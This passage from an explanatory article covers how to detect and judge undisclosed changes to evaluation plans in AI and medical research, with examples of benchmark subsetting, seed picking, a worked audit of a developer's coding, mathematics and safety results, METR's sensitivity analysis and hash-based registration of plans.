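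Dimairo and colleagues also ask for the interim results of treatment groups that researchers dropped, because otherwise readers see only the successes. An AI team should similarly report how many recipes, seeds and checkpoints it started with, and when and why it dropped any. It should show the result from its original plan next to the result from the changed one. CONSERVE 2021, a guideline for trials disrupted by outside events, also calls for a timeline and the likely effect of each important change, according to *Research interrupted*, which describes applying the guideline to a rehabilitation trial during the pandemic. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether the people who built an AI test published a dated plan beforehand, with criteria for choosing and excluding tasks.

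Serval's paper on how language models lose track during long tasks includes several such disclosures. The original scoring program gave each answer only one error label, so one error could hide another. After an outside review, Serval rescored every answer and listed the old values in an appendix. Serval also chose to compare error rates before and after step 200 only after seeing 3 of the 20 runs on one machine, so the paper does not describe that test as preregistered. In the other 17 runs, the error rate still rose from 0.22% to 1.2% per step, so the finding does not depend on the runs that suggested it.

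Many researchers are not this open. Willroth and Atherton (2024) cite a check of 27 psychology studies with registered plans, which found that 93% departed from the plan. More than a third of those reported none of their departures. Hiding a change is riskier than admitting it, though researchers may fear that admitting one will count against them. Willroth and Atherton asked 34 journal editors how departures affect their view of a paper, from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). On average, the editors rated disclosed departures 3.3 and hidden ones discovered during review 1.3.

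### Signs of an undeclared change

If a team discloses nothing, readers have to look for clues. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, describe 44 practices that can make results misleading. Several of them are result-dependent changes that leave visible traces:

| What a reader may notice | What may have happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer questions than the benchmark contains | The team dropped questions until its model won | A subset of only those hard questions that the team's model can solve |
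| An unusual harness | The team chose it after seeing scores | Llama-65B scored about 30% lower on MMLU in one harness than in two others |
| More generous settings for one model | The team tuned its own model's settings and not the baseline's | Gemini's launch compared its majority vote over 32 answers with GPT-4 Turbo's score from a five-example prompt |
| One score with no error range | The team ran the test several times and kept the best result | Scores on the science test GPQA can differ by up to 10% over ten runs |
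| An unexplained random seed | The team tried many and kept the luckiest | The best of 10,000 seeds gave a spurious gain of 1.82% on ImageNet |

None of these clues is proof, since a team may have used fewer questions to save money. Leech and colleagues do not estimate how common the practices are. A reader who finds a clue should ask for the original plan and the full results.

### Judging a study whose rules were broken

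A departure from the plan does not make a result worthless. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* points out that some departures make a test more demanding or its conclusions more valid. To find out what a particular change did, a judge can ask five questions:

1. Was the change blinded?
2. Did it alter the estimand? If so, the result may answer a different question from the one in the report.
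3. Can anyone still run the original analysis? If so, its result should come first.
4. How large would the bias have to be to overturn the finding?
5. Is fresh data available, or could someone collect it?

The judge can then give one of three verdicts. A finding is confirmed if it passes the original test, or would pass it even under the worst plausible assumption about the change. It is suggestive if the evidence favours it but does not meet that standard. It is uninterpretable if a plausible bias that nobody can measure could explain it.

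Suppose a developer reports that its new model is better than its previous one at coding and mathematics, and also safer. The judge obtains the files and finds three undeclared changes. The developer removed 20 coding tasks, added 500 mathematics questions, and replaced the grader for the safety test.

| Question | Coding | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded? | No | No | Unknown |
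| Estimand altered? | Slightly | No | Yes |
| Original analysis possible? | Only a worst case | Yes | No |
| Bias needed to overturn the finding | 50 removed tasks | None, as the original test failed | Two missed answers |
| Fresh data? | Not needed | Possible | Only for the new model |
| Verdict | Confirmed | Suggestive | Uninterpretable |

On coding, the new model passed 585 of the 780 remaining tasks and the old one passed 507, a lead of 10 percentage points. The developer had removed 20 tasks that the new model failed. If the old model passed all 20, which is the worst case, the lead over the original 800 tasks would be 7.3 points. That lead would still be more than four standard errors if the models disagreed on a fifth of the other 780 tasks. Under the same assumption, the developer would have had to remove 50 tasks that the new model failed before the worst-case lead fell below the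 usual threshold for statistical significance.

On mathematics, the developer had planned 1,000 questions. The new model led by 2.4 points on these, or 1.7 standard errors, which was not significant. The developer then added 500 questions and reported a lead of 2.6 points on all 1,500. This lead is 2.3 standard errors, but it does not count as significant because the original test had already failed. Its conditional error was therefore zero, and no extension could validly turn it into a positive result. The new model's 3-point lead on the added questions is encouraging but only 1.5 standard errors. If its true advantage is 2.6 points, a new test with about 2,300 fresh questions would have an 80% chance of detecting it.

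On safety, the old model complied with 12 of 300 harmful requests according to the old grader, and the new model complied with 3 of 300 according to the new grader. If the new grader missed two answers that the old one would have caught, the difference would no longer be statistically significant. The developer did not keep the answers and has withdrawn the old model, so nobody can regrade the old model's answers or collect new ones. The new model may well be safer, but this comparison cannot show it. The judge can still test the new model on its own against a fixed limit.

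These verdicts depend on the judge having found every change. A developer who hid three changes may have hidden more, so the judge should also ask for a list of all the tests the developer ran.

### How much the assumptions matter

A team can make the fourth question easier to answer by publishing its results under several reasonable assumptions, which statisticians call a sensitivity analysis. METR did this in March 2026, after finding a mistake in how it estimated time horizons. The program that fitted its curves of success rate against task length applied a penalty, called regularization, that made the curves too shallow. This raised the estimates for strong models and lowered those for weak ones. Removing the penalty's effect cut recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%.

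METR then examined other choices that someone could reasonably have made differently:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' time horizons |
|---|---|
| A different type of curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Only tasks that are not public | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| A correction for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

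METR notes that most of these alternatives stay within its confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in either direction. It thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the analysis does. But several changes together can matter more than any one of them. Using only private tasks and adjusting for errors in their lengths lowered the corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes.

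Whether this matters depends on the claim. Even the lower figure is more than twice METR's estimate of about two hours for o3, so the finding that time horizons have grown is secure. If time horizons double every 131 days, as METR estimated in January, a 20% cut moves a model back about six weeks on the trend, and a cut from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes moves it back about five months. A claim that Opus 4.6 can handle 12-hour tasks half the time is much weaker, because it depends on choices METR could reasonably have made differently.

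### Speed and secrecy

To keep full records from slowing engineers down, software can record the time, the change and the state of the run, leaving engineers to write only a few lines about what they had seen and why they acted. They need these records only for work that will support a claim. If plans keep changing, a team can register each stage separately. *Multi-Stage Registration*, from metaresearch.nl, recommends this because readers of an ordinary registered plan have to take the researchers' word for when and why they departed from it.

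A more serious objection from developers is that records can reveal trade secrets. A developer can keep a plan private and publish only its *hash*, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters the text. When the developer later shows the plan to a reader or an auditor, that person can recompute the code and check that it matches the published one. Dimairo and colleagues accept a similar delay in medicine, where researchers may withhold their decision rules during a trial if they disclose them afterwards.

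Serval points out that a hash proves a document has not changed, but not when someone wrote it. *LuthorSQL* (2026), on a model that writes database queries, reports that the researchers hashed their plans but had only their own records of the dates. They disclose that they first saved two of the plans together with the results. An independent time stamp is stronger evidence if it comes early enough. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes a study whose researchers had their hashes recorded in the Bitcoin blockchain. For three steps of the study, the stamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so readers have to trust the researchers' logs for the order of events in those steps.

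Readers have to take less on trust when researchers write their plan before the data could exist. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers registered their datasets, settings and exclusion rules on 25 March 2026, then applied them to six models released later.

Even when plans are reliably dated, a developer can seal ten different ones and open only the one that succeeded. An outside auditor can prevent this by counting the sealed plans. The auditor can also read the full record in confidence and publish only the verdict and the reasons for it, although readers then have to trust the auditor. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a way to audit AI research agents in which a separate evaluator keeps the final scores sealed until the agent's entry is fixed. Every audit that starts uses up part of an error budget, even if nobody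 finishes it, so a developer who starts ten audits and publishes one has used part of the budget on all ten.
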